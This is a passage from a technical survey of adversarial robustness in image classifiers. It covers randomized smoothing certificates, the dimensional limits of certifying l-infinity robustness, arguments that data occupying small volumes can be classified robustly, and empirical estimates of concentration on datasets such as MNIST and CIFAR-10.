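| 100 | 29% | 0.005% |
| 167 | 37% | 1% |

Sutton and his co-authors used noise at most ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation. The 1% error rate that Ford and his co-authors used requires noise 24 or 167 times as long as the distance to a flat boundary. Noise can therefore reveal vulnerability, but only if it is strong enough to cause errors.

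Studies disagree more about training on noise. Ford and colleagues found that this training moderately improved adversarial robustness, while Sutton and colleagues found little benefit and a large loss of accuracy. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, report that it removed roughly 90% of adversarial errors on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noise with σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

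### Using half-spaces to guarantee robustness

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier f into a more robust classifier g. To label an image, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to it many times and returns the label that f gives most often. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if f gives one label to a fraction p > 1/2 of the noisy copies, no perturbation of ℓ2 length below σΦ⁻¹(p) changes g's label.

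1. A perturbation v moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by v. Let A be the region where f gives the winning label, which holds a fraction p of the cloud before the move.
2. Of all regions that hold a fraction p, the one that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to v, with the cloud moving towards that boundary. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on distinguishing two distributions.
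3. After the move, this half-space holds Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖v‖/σ). That is more than 1/2 as long as ‖v‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so A still wins.

The same number appears in both theorems because half-spaces gain the least probability when they expand and lose the most when the Gaussian moves. With σ = 0.1 and 1% of noisy copies wrong, half of the copies lie within 0.23 of an error of f, and g gives the same answer for every image within 0.23 of the clean one. p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius for g, because f's errors could form the worst-case half-space.

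In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labelled under all perturbations with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. More noise let them certify images against larger perturbations but reduced accuracy. For perturbations with a length below 3, they certified 12% of images, using a network whose accuracy on unperturbed images was 44%.

p has to be estimated by sampling. If f gives the same label to all of 100,000 noisy copies, one can certify a radius of 3.8σ with 99.9% confidence, in any number of dimensions. Ten million copies would raise the radius only to 4.8σ. Sutton and colleagues warn that defences based on random noise may need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. That is true of searching for errors of f, but the guarantee for g doesn't require finding them.

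### The difficulty with ℓ∞

The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ2 ball of radius r has radius r/√n. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.33/255 on a 224 × 224 image. Certifying 8/255 on the larger image with 100,000 samples would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

Three papers from 2020 show that other kinds of noise don't remove this problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. In their proof, f depends only on the sum of the coordinates, so its boundary is again flat. The noise changes this sum by about σ√n, while an adversary who adds ε to every coordinate changes it by nε. An ε of order σ/√n is therefore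 enough to change the answer, and the same scaling holds for Gaussian noise.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) covers any noise distribution that gives a guarantee for every base classifier. Such noise must look nearly the same after any permitted shift, because otherwise some classifier could detect the shift. Shifts of ±ε in every coordinate have length ε√n, and at least n/2 shifts of about this length point in mutually perpendicular directions. The noise must spread widely along all of them, so its variance must grow in proportion to n for 99% of the pixels.

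Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, point out that a need for large noise doesn't by itself prove a loss of accuracy. They prove directly that, for large n, no smoothing method that uses only label probabilities can certify nontrivial accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius beyond the order of 1/√n, even if the noise distribution varies from input to input.

The problem may be less severe for real images, because more noise can be added to a larger image before its content disappears. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64 pixels across and doubled σ, and the certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. At a radius of 2/255, they certified 62.6% of CIFAR-10 test images.

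*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the ℓ2 radius of 5/√n times a quantile of the noise's length, where n is the dimension. This bound shrinks with dimension only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Gaussian noise has length about σ√n, so its bound is roughly 5σ in every dimension.

### Later work on smoothing

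Smoothing has had more success with other perturbations. For the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, Yang and colleagues certified 39% of ImageNet images at a radius of 4, up from 14% with earlier methods. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists extensions to geometric transformations and still describes smoothing as the state of the art in certification, because it works with large networks of any design. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticizes smoothing for needing thousands of network runs per image and leaving a small chance of a false certificate. It instead builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant, whose guarantees are certain.

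One way around the limits is to use more information than the label probabilities. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives a new certified radius from Lipschitz continuity, to narrow the gap between certified robustness and the robustness measured by running attacks.

The guarantee can fail if a system discards some noisy copies before counting votes, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*. In their one-dimensional example, σ = 1 and the input is −0.1. The system labels noisy values below −1 as 0 and those above 1 as 1, and discards the rest. Label 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, although the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Dividing each label's votes by the total number of noisy copies, including discarded ones, gives the correct radius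 of 0.1.

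## Do the bounds hold when the data fill only a tiny part of the input space?

The limits that Shafahi and colleagues proved for the cube no longer constrain robustness when a class occupies too small a share of the volume, and photographs occupy an extremely small share. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) based a reply to the impossibility theorems on this point in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data occupy a tiny volume, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart.

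They call such data "concentrated", meaning that nearly all the probability lies in a set of tiny volume. This is a separate property from concentration of measure, which describes how quickly a set's probability grows as the set expands. Pal, Vidal and Sulam switched to "localized" in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) to avoid the confusion, though "small-volume" would be plainer.

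### Why robustness requires a small volume

Suppose all inputs lie in an n-dimensional ball B of radius 1. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the robust risk of a classifier at budget ε is the probability that the classifier gives an answer other than the original input's true label under some perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε.

By Theorem 2.1, if a classifier has a robust risk of at most δ, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability on a set with volume at most V · exp(−nε), where V is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

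1. The robust risk is an average over the classes, so for at least one class, k, the risk is at most δ.
2. Let A be the region with label k, and let its core be the points of A that are at least ε from the edge of A. An input of class k withstands every perturbation only if it lies in the core, so the core holds at least 1 − δ of the class.
3. Expanding the core by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality is a lower bound on the volume of such an expansion. It implies that Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(core)^(1/n) + ε · Vol(B)^(1/n).
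4. A is part of B, so Vol(B) is at least Vol(A). The core's volume is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A), which is at most exp(−nε) · Vol(A).

All possible CIFAR-10 images fit in a ball of radius 27.7 around mid-grey. If we rescale this ball to radius 1, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes ε = 0.018, and exp(−nε) is about 10⁻²⁴.

Most of this reduction, though, comes from Pal and colleagues' assumption that no perturbation within the budget can take an input out of the ball. The data must then lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full volume, whether or not a robust classifier exists. Robustness only replaces the volume of the whole ball with the volume of one label's region, which is half as large if two labels share the ball equally.

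Without the assumption, data can fill a large volume and still be classified robustly. A flat cut through the centre of the CIFAR-10 ball divides it in half. In each half, the points more than 0.5 from the cut make up 16% of the ball's volume. If two classes are spread evenly, one over each of these regions, the cut classifies them perfectly under every perturbation of length up to 0.5.

The 2024 paper has a version without this weakness, for an adversary who may change m of the n values in any way. If a class withstands such changes, at least 1 − δ of its probability must lie on a set that fills at most exp(−m²/n)/(1 − V) of the cube, where V is again the volume with that label. For n = 3,072 and V = 1/2, this set fills at most 2.5% of the cube if the class withstands 116 changes, and less than a trillionth if it withstands 300.

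### Why the classes must also stay apart

Having data that fill only a small volume is not enough for robustness, because all the classes could share the same small set, and then no classifier would even be accurate.

Data that fill only a tiny part of the space can also be just as vulnerable as data that fill all of it. Pal and colleagues consider inputs distributed uniformly on a smaller cube, with every value between 0 and a. For a = 0.5 and n = 3,072, this cube has less than 10⁻⁹²⁴ of the volume of the full cube. Yet sets in it grow just as fast in the Hamming distance, and in ℓ2 half the distance is enough for the same growth. Suppose two classes each fill half of the small cube, and a classifier gives each label to half of it. By the bound of Shafahi and colleagues, at least 98.6% of a class is misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a point with the other label.

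The stronger condition of Pal and colleagues therefore includes a distance. Each class k must have a set Sₖ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of class k may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. By Theorem 3.1, a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ then exists.

The classifier assigns label k to every point that is within ε of Sₖ but not within ε of any other class's set, and any label to the remaining points. If an input in Sₖ is more than 2ε from all the other sets, a perturbation of length ε leaves it within ε of Sₖ and more than ε from the others, so its label doesn't change. At most δ + γ of class k fails to meet these conditions.

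This proof does not use the volume of the sets. The two pieces of the CIFAR-10 ball satisfy the distance condition even though each fills 16% of the ball.

Separation is also necessary for robustness, apart from the exact values of δ and γ. Suppose a classifier is robust at budget ε, and let Sₖ be the set of inputs x for which it gives label k to every point within ε of x. The sets for two different labels must be more than 2ε apart, because otherwise the midpoint between a point in one and a point in the other would need both labels. So a robust classifier exists almost exactly when the classes are separated in this sense.

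Pal and colleagues suggest that another construction might need a separation of only ε instead of 2ε, but this cannot work in general. If each of two classes is a single point and the points are 1.5ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, so any label for it is wrong for one class.

### A class with infinite density on the sphere

Pal and colleagues constructed two equally common classes on the unit sphere to show that an impossibility theorem can become vacuous. Distances are measured along the surface. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density at distance θ from P is proportional to 1/sinⁿ⁻²θ. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere.

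The points at distance θ from P form a smaller sphere, whose surface area is proportional to sinⁿ⁻²θ. This factor cancels the density's dependence on θ, so θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The density of class 1 is infinite at P. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues depends on the highest density of the class, so it guarantees nothing here.

A flat cut at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly. Its robust risk for a budget ε of up to 0.1 follows from a short calculation:

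- An adversary can move an input of class 1 across the cut if θ is greater than 0.1 − ε. This has probability ε/0.1, or 10ε.
- An adversary can move an input of class 2 across the cut if it lies within ε of the cap around P. In 100 dimensions, even a cap of radius 0.2 covers less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of the sphere, so this probability is negligible.
- Each class has probability 1/2, so the robust risk is about 5ε.

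At ε = 0.05, the risk is 25% however many dimensions are added. For two classes that each fill half of a 3,072-dimensional sphere evenly, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives a risk of at least 97% at the same ε.

A cut at distance 0.3 from P does far better. No perturbation shorter than 0.2 causes an error on class 1, and in 100 dimensions less than 10⁻³⁰ of class 2 is vulnerable to perturbations that short. The classifier is robust because nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.5 away from class 1. The infinite density only means that the theorem gives no useful bound.

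Class 2 is still spread evenly over almost the whole sphere, so the error-based bounds apply to it. The flat cuts are exempt from them only because they make practically no errors on class 2.

### The argument from human vision

Pal and colleagues apply their theorem to photographs by treating people as a classifier. People recognize most natural images correctly even after small ℓ2 perturbations. By Theorem 2.1, photographs must then be concentrated in a small volume of the input space, where the earlier impossibility results can fail. In slides for a talk about the paper, they put this more strongly, calling those results "vacuous for natural data-distributions".

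If people withstand all perturbations within some budget, as this argument assumes, that alone shows that a robust classifier exists for that budget. The argument's conclusion about volume affects only the bounds that depend on density. The theorems of Fawzi, Mahloujifar, Dohmatob and their co-authors allow data with zero volume, such as a Gaussian on a 100-dimensional plane in pixel space.

People sometimes confuse a 6 with a badly written 5, yet seem robust to small perturbations. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign of slack in the analysis behind Mahloujifar and colleagues' error-based bounds. But Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem is about concentrated distributions. If people make errors and are still robust at some perturbation budget, then images are not concentrated enough for the theorem to apply at that budget.

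The argument also gives no numbers, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that nobody knows the values of C, ε and δ for human vision. The argument doesn't show how to build the classifier either. Pal and colleagues point out that the sets of cat and dog images may be so complex that finding a robust classifier is computationally hard.

They did construct a classifier for simpler data, in which each class lies near a low-dimensional plane. The classifier expresses an input as a combination of a few training images and returns the most common label among them. For handwritten digits scaled to length 1, it certified some perturbations much larger than those randomized smoothing certified. For CIFAR-10, they applied the method to features computed by another neural network, and left open whether small changes to the photograph could greatly alter those features.

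### Classes on separate surfaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, analysed data with no volume in the input space. In their model, each class lies on its own manifold, a smooth surface with k dimensions, where k is much smaller than n. The difference n − k, called the codimension, is the number of independent directions in which an adversary can leave the surface.

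A robust classifier must correctly classify every point within ε of the surface on which the data lie. These points form a tube around the surface. The decision axis is the set of points whose nearest data points belong to two or more classes. If r is the smallest distance from the data to this axis, then for any ε below r, using the axis as the decision boundary classifies the whole tube correctly. When two classes lie on separate surfaces, r is half the smallest distance between them.

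The best boundary depends on the norm. For the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the best boundary for ℓ2 lies midway between the classes, 0.15 from each. In 500 dimensions, the best boundary for ℓ∞ comes within about 0.033 of the inner sphere in ℓ2 distance.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attribute adversarial examples to how classifiers learn. Adversarial training teaches a network the right answer in a ball around each training input, but these balls may cover very little of the tube. Suppose k = 10, n = 3,072, the surface is flat, and a regular grid of training points is just dense enough for balls of radius ε to cover the surface. Their volume bound implies that the balls cover less than one part in 10¹¹ of the tube, because nearly all the tube's volume lies away from the surface.

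A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input, extends its answers much further in those directions. It classifies the tube correctly if every point of the surface has a training input within 2(r − ε). A learner that is only known to be right within r of each training input needs a training input within r − ε of every point. For two parallel flat surfaces, this learner needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20. But the comparison assumes that the learner may behave arbitrarily at points more than r from every training input, whereas a real network also generalizes to such points.

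A nearest-neighbour classifier also needs a dense training sample. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an input can be far from all other classes and still be closer to one of them than to any training input of its own class.

### How far apart are the classes in image datasets?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues took four datasets and measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. One dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine classes. The table shows the smallest distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column is half the smaller of the two distances, which is the largest budget at which the perturbation balls around differently labelled images cannot overlap.

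| Dataset | Budget in their experiments | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Largest budget without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

On CIFAR-10, the images would allow a budget of about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The margin is smallest on SVHN, at 1.5 times the usual budget. Yang and colleagues first removed a few images, including identical pictures with different labels. Such duplicates are rare in other collections too. *OCCAM* (2024) reports 8 among 40,000 ImageNet images and none in CIFAR-10.

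They also proved that if the classes themselves, and not only the samples, are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate under all perturbations of size up to r. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not inherently conflict on these datasets.

To check whether ordinary networks could represent such a classifier, they trained some on the test images as well as the training images. Under attack, these networks classified at least 99.9% of test images correctly for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. In 2020, their best CIFAR-10 network trained without the test images reached 52%. These results show that a network can classify a known set of images robustly, but not that it could do so for new ones.

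Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a sample do not establish how far apart the distributions are. Their own check with random labels shows that the sample may be weak evidence of that separation. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images with different random labels was still 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets. Both are more than twice the perturbation budget of 0.031, so a dataset with no pattern to learn would also pass their separation test. MNIST with random labels passes too, but SVHN and Restricted ImageNet do not.

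Random points in high dimensions are far apart even when the classes touch. Suppose inputs are standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions and the label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. Then 95% of inputs lie within ℓ2 distance 1.96 of the boundary. Yet among 50,000 random inputs, the closest two with different labels are almost certainly more than 8 apart. Someone who looked only at this sample might infer that a classifier could withstand perturbations of length 4.

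The measured distances are also a poor guide to how large training perturbations should be. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that CIFAR-10 networks were most accurate overall when the training perturbations were less than a fifth of the size that the class separation suggested.

### What a smooth generator still implies

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues and the separation theorem fit together, because a smooth generator limits how far apart the classes can be. Suppose a single generator with Lipschitz constant L produces two equally common classes from Gaussian vectors. If two sets of images are 2ε apart, the corresponding sets of latent vectors are at least 2ε/L apart. By the Gaussian inequality, two sets that far apart cannot together hold nearly all the probability. It follows that

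δ + γ ≥ 2Φ(ε/L) − 1.

Theorem 3.1 therefore guarantees a robust risk of at least 68% for ε = L and at least 8% for ε = L/10. The volume of the data doesn't appear in this bound. A generator with 100 latent dimensions usually produces a set of images with zero volume in a 3,072-dimensional space, and the bound still applies.

A continuous generator also produces a connected set of images, so if the classes together make up the whole set, there can be no complete gap between them. Classes on separate surfaces, as in the model of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, therefore require a discontinuous generator of the kind Fawzi and his co-authors recommended. The dispute is about how many natural images lie between classes, and this can't be determined from the volume that natural images occupy or from the closest pairs in a sample.

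### Later work on small-volume data

Checking the separation condition for photographs requires knowing the sets Sₖ. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), Emmanouilidis, Ding, Vidal and colleagues note that these sets are implicit and their parameters hard to estimate. They therefore derived conditions for the case where each class is Gaussian, using an ellipsoid around each class's mean as that class's set.

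In high dimensions, such ellipsoids can fail the condition even when a robust classifier exists. For example, two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions could have standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 6 apart. A ball that holds 95% of one class has a radius of about 57, so expanding it by 2 makes it contain nearly all of the other class. Yet a flat boundary midway between the means has a robust risk of only 2.3% at a budget of 1.

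Their practical classifier doesn't depend on the ellipsoids being separate. A pretrained network turns each photograph into a list of features. The classifier fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, then chooses the class whose Gaussian best fits the image's features. On CIFAR-10, Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 90% accuracy on unperturbed images and 78% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 60% for the best earlier method in their table. On ImageNet, they report 46% at a budget of 1, compared with 67% for a method based on diffusion models.

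These figures are not strict guarantees for photographs. The certificate needs an upper bound on how fast the features can change near each image, but the sampling method used, CLEVER, only estimates this rate. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the content the same. As the resolution increased, the share of the input space that each class occupied fell exponentially, which makes the bound of Shafahi and colleagues less and less informative. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct, for both standard networks and networks designed to be more robust. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of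 the data or the architecture of the networks.

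## Are image datasets concentrated enough for the bounds to matter?

The bounds that start from errors depend on the concentration function h(α, ε), not on the volume of the data or the distances between images. This function is the smallest probability that a set of probability α can have after being expanded by ε. For CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, if h were 50% at α = 5%, no classifier with an error rate of 5% or more could be robust on more than half of the photographs. If h were 6%, the limit would be 94%.

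*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated h from samples of real images, without a generator or a formula for the distribution. Two years later, Prescott, Zhang and Evans found much lower values with a simpler method.

### Searching for a set that grows slowly

It is hard to compute h because the probability distribution of photographs is unknown and nobody can check every possible set. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate a set's probability by the share of sampled images it contains, and they search only a simple family of sets, such as unions of a few balls. Among the sets in this family that contain at least a fraction α of the sampled images, they look for the one whose ε-expansion contains the fewest.

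Because h is a minimum over all sets, any single set gives an upper bound on it. If a set contains 5% of photographs and its expansion contains 18%, then h is at most 18%, and a classifier that is wrong on exactly that set would be robust on the other 82%. The estimate of h is too high if the family of sets searched lacks the one with the smallest expansion, or if the search misses the best set in the family. Either error makes the data look more concentrated than they are.

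Only sampling error can make the data look less concentrated than it is. Almost no two CIFAR-10 photographs lie within 8/255 of each other, so one could draw a tiny ball around each of 5% of the images, expand the balls by 8/255 and capture no other image in the sample. The set would seem to hold 5% of the data and not grow, but it would contain practically no new photographs.

Their Theorem 3.3 gives a condition that prevents this. Let G be the family of sets and h_G the minimum over that family alone. Suppose the sample is large enough that, for every set in G and every expansion of such a set, the share of the sample is within δ of the true probability. The estimate then lies between

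h_G(α − δ, ε) − δ and h_G(α + δ, ε) + δ.

Both the sets and their expansions must therefore be simple. Sets whose boundaries are defined by a neural network may not be simple enough, because nobody knows how complex their expansions are. When Mahloujifar and colleagues tried such sets, the results on new images differed greatly from those on the sample.

Another theorem lets the family become richer as the sample grows. The family consists of unions of T balls for ℓ2, and of the regions outside T boxes for ℓ∞. If the distribution is well behaved and the sample contains at least T⁴ images, the minimum over the family converges to h as T increases.

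This supports the general approach but is little evidence that any particular estimate is accurate. For CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues used up to 75 boxes. Even when T, the number of boxes, is only 40, T⁴ is 2.56 million, while the dataset has 60,000 photographs. The theorem also assumes that the search finds the best set in each family, which theirs does not guarantee.

But the upper bounds don't depend on this theorem. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose each set using training images and then measured it on separate test images. For a fixed set and 10,000 test images, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

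### Boxes and balls

For ℓ∞, they assumed that photographs form dense clusters. If an error region touches a cluster, a small expansion may cover much of it, so the region should stay at least ε away. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Rank the training images by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the fraction q with the shortest distances.
2. Group these images into T clusters.
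3. Enclose each cluster in a box that is as small as possible.
4. Widen every box by ε on all sides, and let the error region be everything outside the widened boxes.
5. Repeat with different values of q, and choose the error region with the lowest adversarial risk among those that hold at least a fraction α of the images.

Every image inside one of the original boxes is at least ε from the error region, so the adversarial risk is at most the share of images outside those boxes.

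They compared the results with two networks that Aleksander Madry and his co-authors had trained adversarially, setting α to each network's error rate. The sets they found were slightly larger than α:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network's error rate | Network's adversarial risk | Probability of the set | After expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

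On MNIST, the network seemed close to the best possible robustness for its error rate. On CIFAR-10, concentration could not explain a gap of 24 percentage points. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that either more robust classifiers were possible or something other than concentration hindered learning them.

For ℓ2, the algorithm builds the error region out of balls, one at a time. At each step, it tries every training image as a centre, with a range of radii, and adds the ball that captures the fewest extra images when it expands. On CIFAR-10, a region containing 5.1% of the images grew to only 5.8% at a perturbation budget of 0.49, close to the usual 0.5. On MNIST, a region containing 1.1% grew to 2.1% at a budget of 1.5. The most robust network in the comparison had an error rate of 1% and an adversarial risk of 20%.

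Gilmer and colleagues had earlier used half-spaces for the same purpose. On CIFAR-10, their half-space did almost as well as the balls, growing from 5.3% to 5.9%. On MNIST, at a budget of 3.16, their half-space did worse, growing from 1.2% to 9.7%, while the balls grew from 1.0% to 4.2%.

Variation in brightness is enough to explain why the CIFAR-10 figures are so low. The photographs' brightness has a standard deviation of about 7 in ℓ2 distance, so a perturbation of length 0.49 changes it by at most 0.07 standard deviations. If brightness had a Gaussian distribution, only 5.8% of photographs would be among the brightest 5% or become that bright after such a perturbation. This explanation requires only that the photographs vary in some direction by much more than the length of the perturbation, not that they form clusters.

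### The Gaussian inequality for correlated pixels

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues questioned how close such estimates come to the true limit. One way to find out is to test the method on artificial data with a known formula for h. The original Gaussian inequality gives such a formula only for ℓ2 distances and uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, so Prescott and colleagues extended it before designing a new search.

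Suppose the data are Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which records the variance of each coordinate and how the coordinates vary together. Let distances be in an ℓp norm with p at least 2, which includes ℓ∞. Their Theorem 3.3 states that if a set A has probability Φ(a), its ε-expansion has probability at least

Φ(a + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p).

Here Σ^(1/2) is the square root of the matrix Σ. Its p-norm is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's ℓp length. The proof has two steps.

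1. For a standard Gaussian, use the fact that the ℓp norm of a vector is never larger than its ℓ2 norm. Every point within ℓ2 distance ε of A is also within ℓp distance ε, so the ℓp expansion contains the ℓ2 expansion. The original inequality then gives the result.
2. Write any other Gaussian vector as x = θ + Σ^(1/2)z, where θ is the mean and z is standard Gaussian. A step of length t in z moves x by at most t · ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p. A budget of ε for x therefore allows a step of at least ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p in z.

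The second step is essentially the argument of Fawzi and colleagues for a linear generator, with the matrix norm as its Lipschitz constant.

In ℓ2, the bound is exact, and the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces with boundaries perpendicular to the direction in which the data vary most. In ℓ∞, the bound is exact for a standard Gaussian but can be far too low when pixels are correlated. For example, if an image's 3,072 colour values all have standard deviation σ and rise and fall almost exactly together, the matrix norm is about √3,072 · σ, or 55σ, so the theorem guarantees growth only to about Φ(a + ε/(55σ)). But these images differ almost entirely in brightness, so they lie close to a line, and the true minimum is about Φ(a + ε/σ).

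So the theorem could not determine h for photographs even if they were Gaussian, but it suggests that half-spaces are a good family to search. Zhang and Evans later proved in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) that half-spaces also grow most slowly in ℓ2 when the data form two equally common, round Gaussian clusters of the same width.

### Searching half-spaces

A half-space consists of the points x for which a weighted sum w·x is at most some threshold. If w·x exceeds the threshold by s, the ℓ∞ distance from x to the half-space is s/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The expansion of a half-space is therefore another half-space, and one can count exactly how many images it contains.

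For a half-space to grow slowly, its weights w must make w·x vary a lot between images while ‖w‖₁ stays small. To find such weights, Prescott and colleagues first compute the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the images vary along them. They then raise the weights of each component to increasingly high powers, keeping their signs. This makes the largest weights dominate, so the direction turns towards a single coordinate axis. For each candidate, they set the threshold so that the half-space holds a fraction α of the images, and they keep the half-space that grows least.

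To test the method, they drew 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and used an ℓ∞ budget of 1. For α = 50%, the true value of h is Φ(1), or 84.13%, and their average estimate was 84.18%. For α = 5%, the true value is 25.95%, and they obtained 26.4%. About 1,000 samples were enough to get within one percentage point in the α = 5% case.

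The box-based method performed very badly on the same data. For α = 5%, it gave 89.8%, more than three times the true value. For α = 50%, it found no set whose expansion left out any of the data. A Gaussian has no separate clusters to enclose, and a box that holds many of its points must be wide in all 784 directions.

The two methods also gave very different results for images. The table shows the probability of the best set after expansion, measured on test images:

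| Dataset | α | ℓ∞ budget | Boxes | Half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 18.9% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

An expansion contains the original set, so h is at least α. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, h therefore lies between 5% and about 6.3%, and a better search could lower the estimate by at most about 1.3 percentage points.

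The new estimates also overturn the earlier conclusion about MNIST. A half-space containing 1.25% of the digits expands to contain only 1.75% of them at a budget of 0.3, so an adversarial risk of 10.7% was not close to the limit. It had looked close only because the earlier estimate used boxes, which were a poor choice of set.

Sampling error is unlikely to have produced these low numbers. Prescott and colleagues used one half of each dataset to choose the half-space and the other half to measure it. For CIFAR-10, the second half contains 30,000 photographs, so the standard error of the 6.3% is about 0.14 percentage points. This check is much more useful than the general guarantee for half-spaces, which, with the constants in their proof, would require more than 20 billion images to ensure an accuracy of one percentage point.

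The half-space for CIFAR-10 can be as simple as a threshold on one colour value. Such a value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of about 0.25, and 8/255 is an eighth of that. If the value had a Gaussian distribution, the set of the 5% of photographs in which it is highest would grow to about 6.5%, almost as little as the best half-space. The adversary may also change the other 3,071 values, but that doesn't help to reach this set.

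Zhang and Evans also checked this with a different family of sets. They used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs to choose up to ten hypercubes, each centred on an image, and another 5,000 to measure them. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a set containing 4.8% of the test images grew to 7.6%. Zhang and Evans placed the errors inside the hypercubes, whereas Mahloujifar and colleagues had placed them outside a collection of boxes, and this change alone removes most of the growth. Growth was also slow at larger budgets, reaching about 12% at 16/255.

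### Why concentration does not explain the networks' errors

If concentration made a network vulnerable, every set as large as its error region would grow about as fast as that region does, but the half-spaces grow far more slowly. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration was not the only reason existing classifiers were vulnerable. Prescott and colleagues' lower estimates led them to rule it out as an important factor on these datasets.

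Networks have improved since then, but the gap remains. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports on the networks in RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard set of attacks. The most robust network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unperturbed images and 75.3% of images under attack. Its adversarial risk of 24.7% is lower than the 29.2% that the boxes gave in 2019. This does not violate a limit, because the earlier figure applied to classifiers with an error rate of at least 12.7% and was only an upper bound on h.

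Because the error rates differ, the increases in percentage points are not directly comparable. The last column of the next table therefore converts each increase into the distance a half-space would have to expand in a standard Gaussian for its probability to grow by the same amount.

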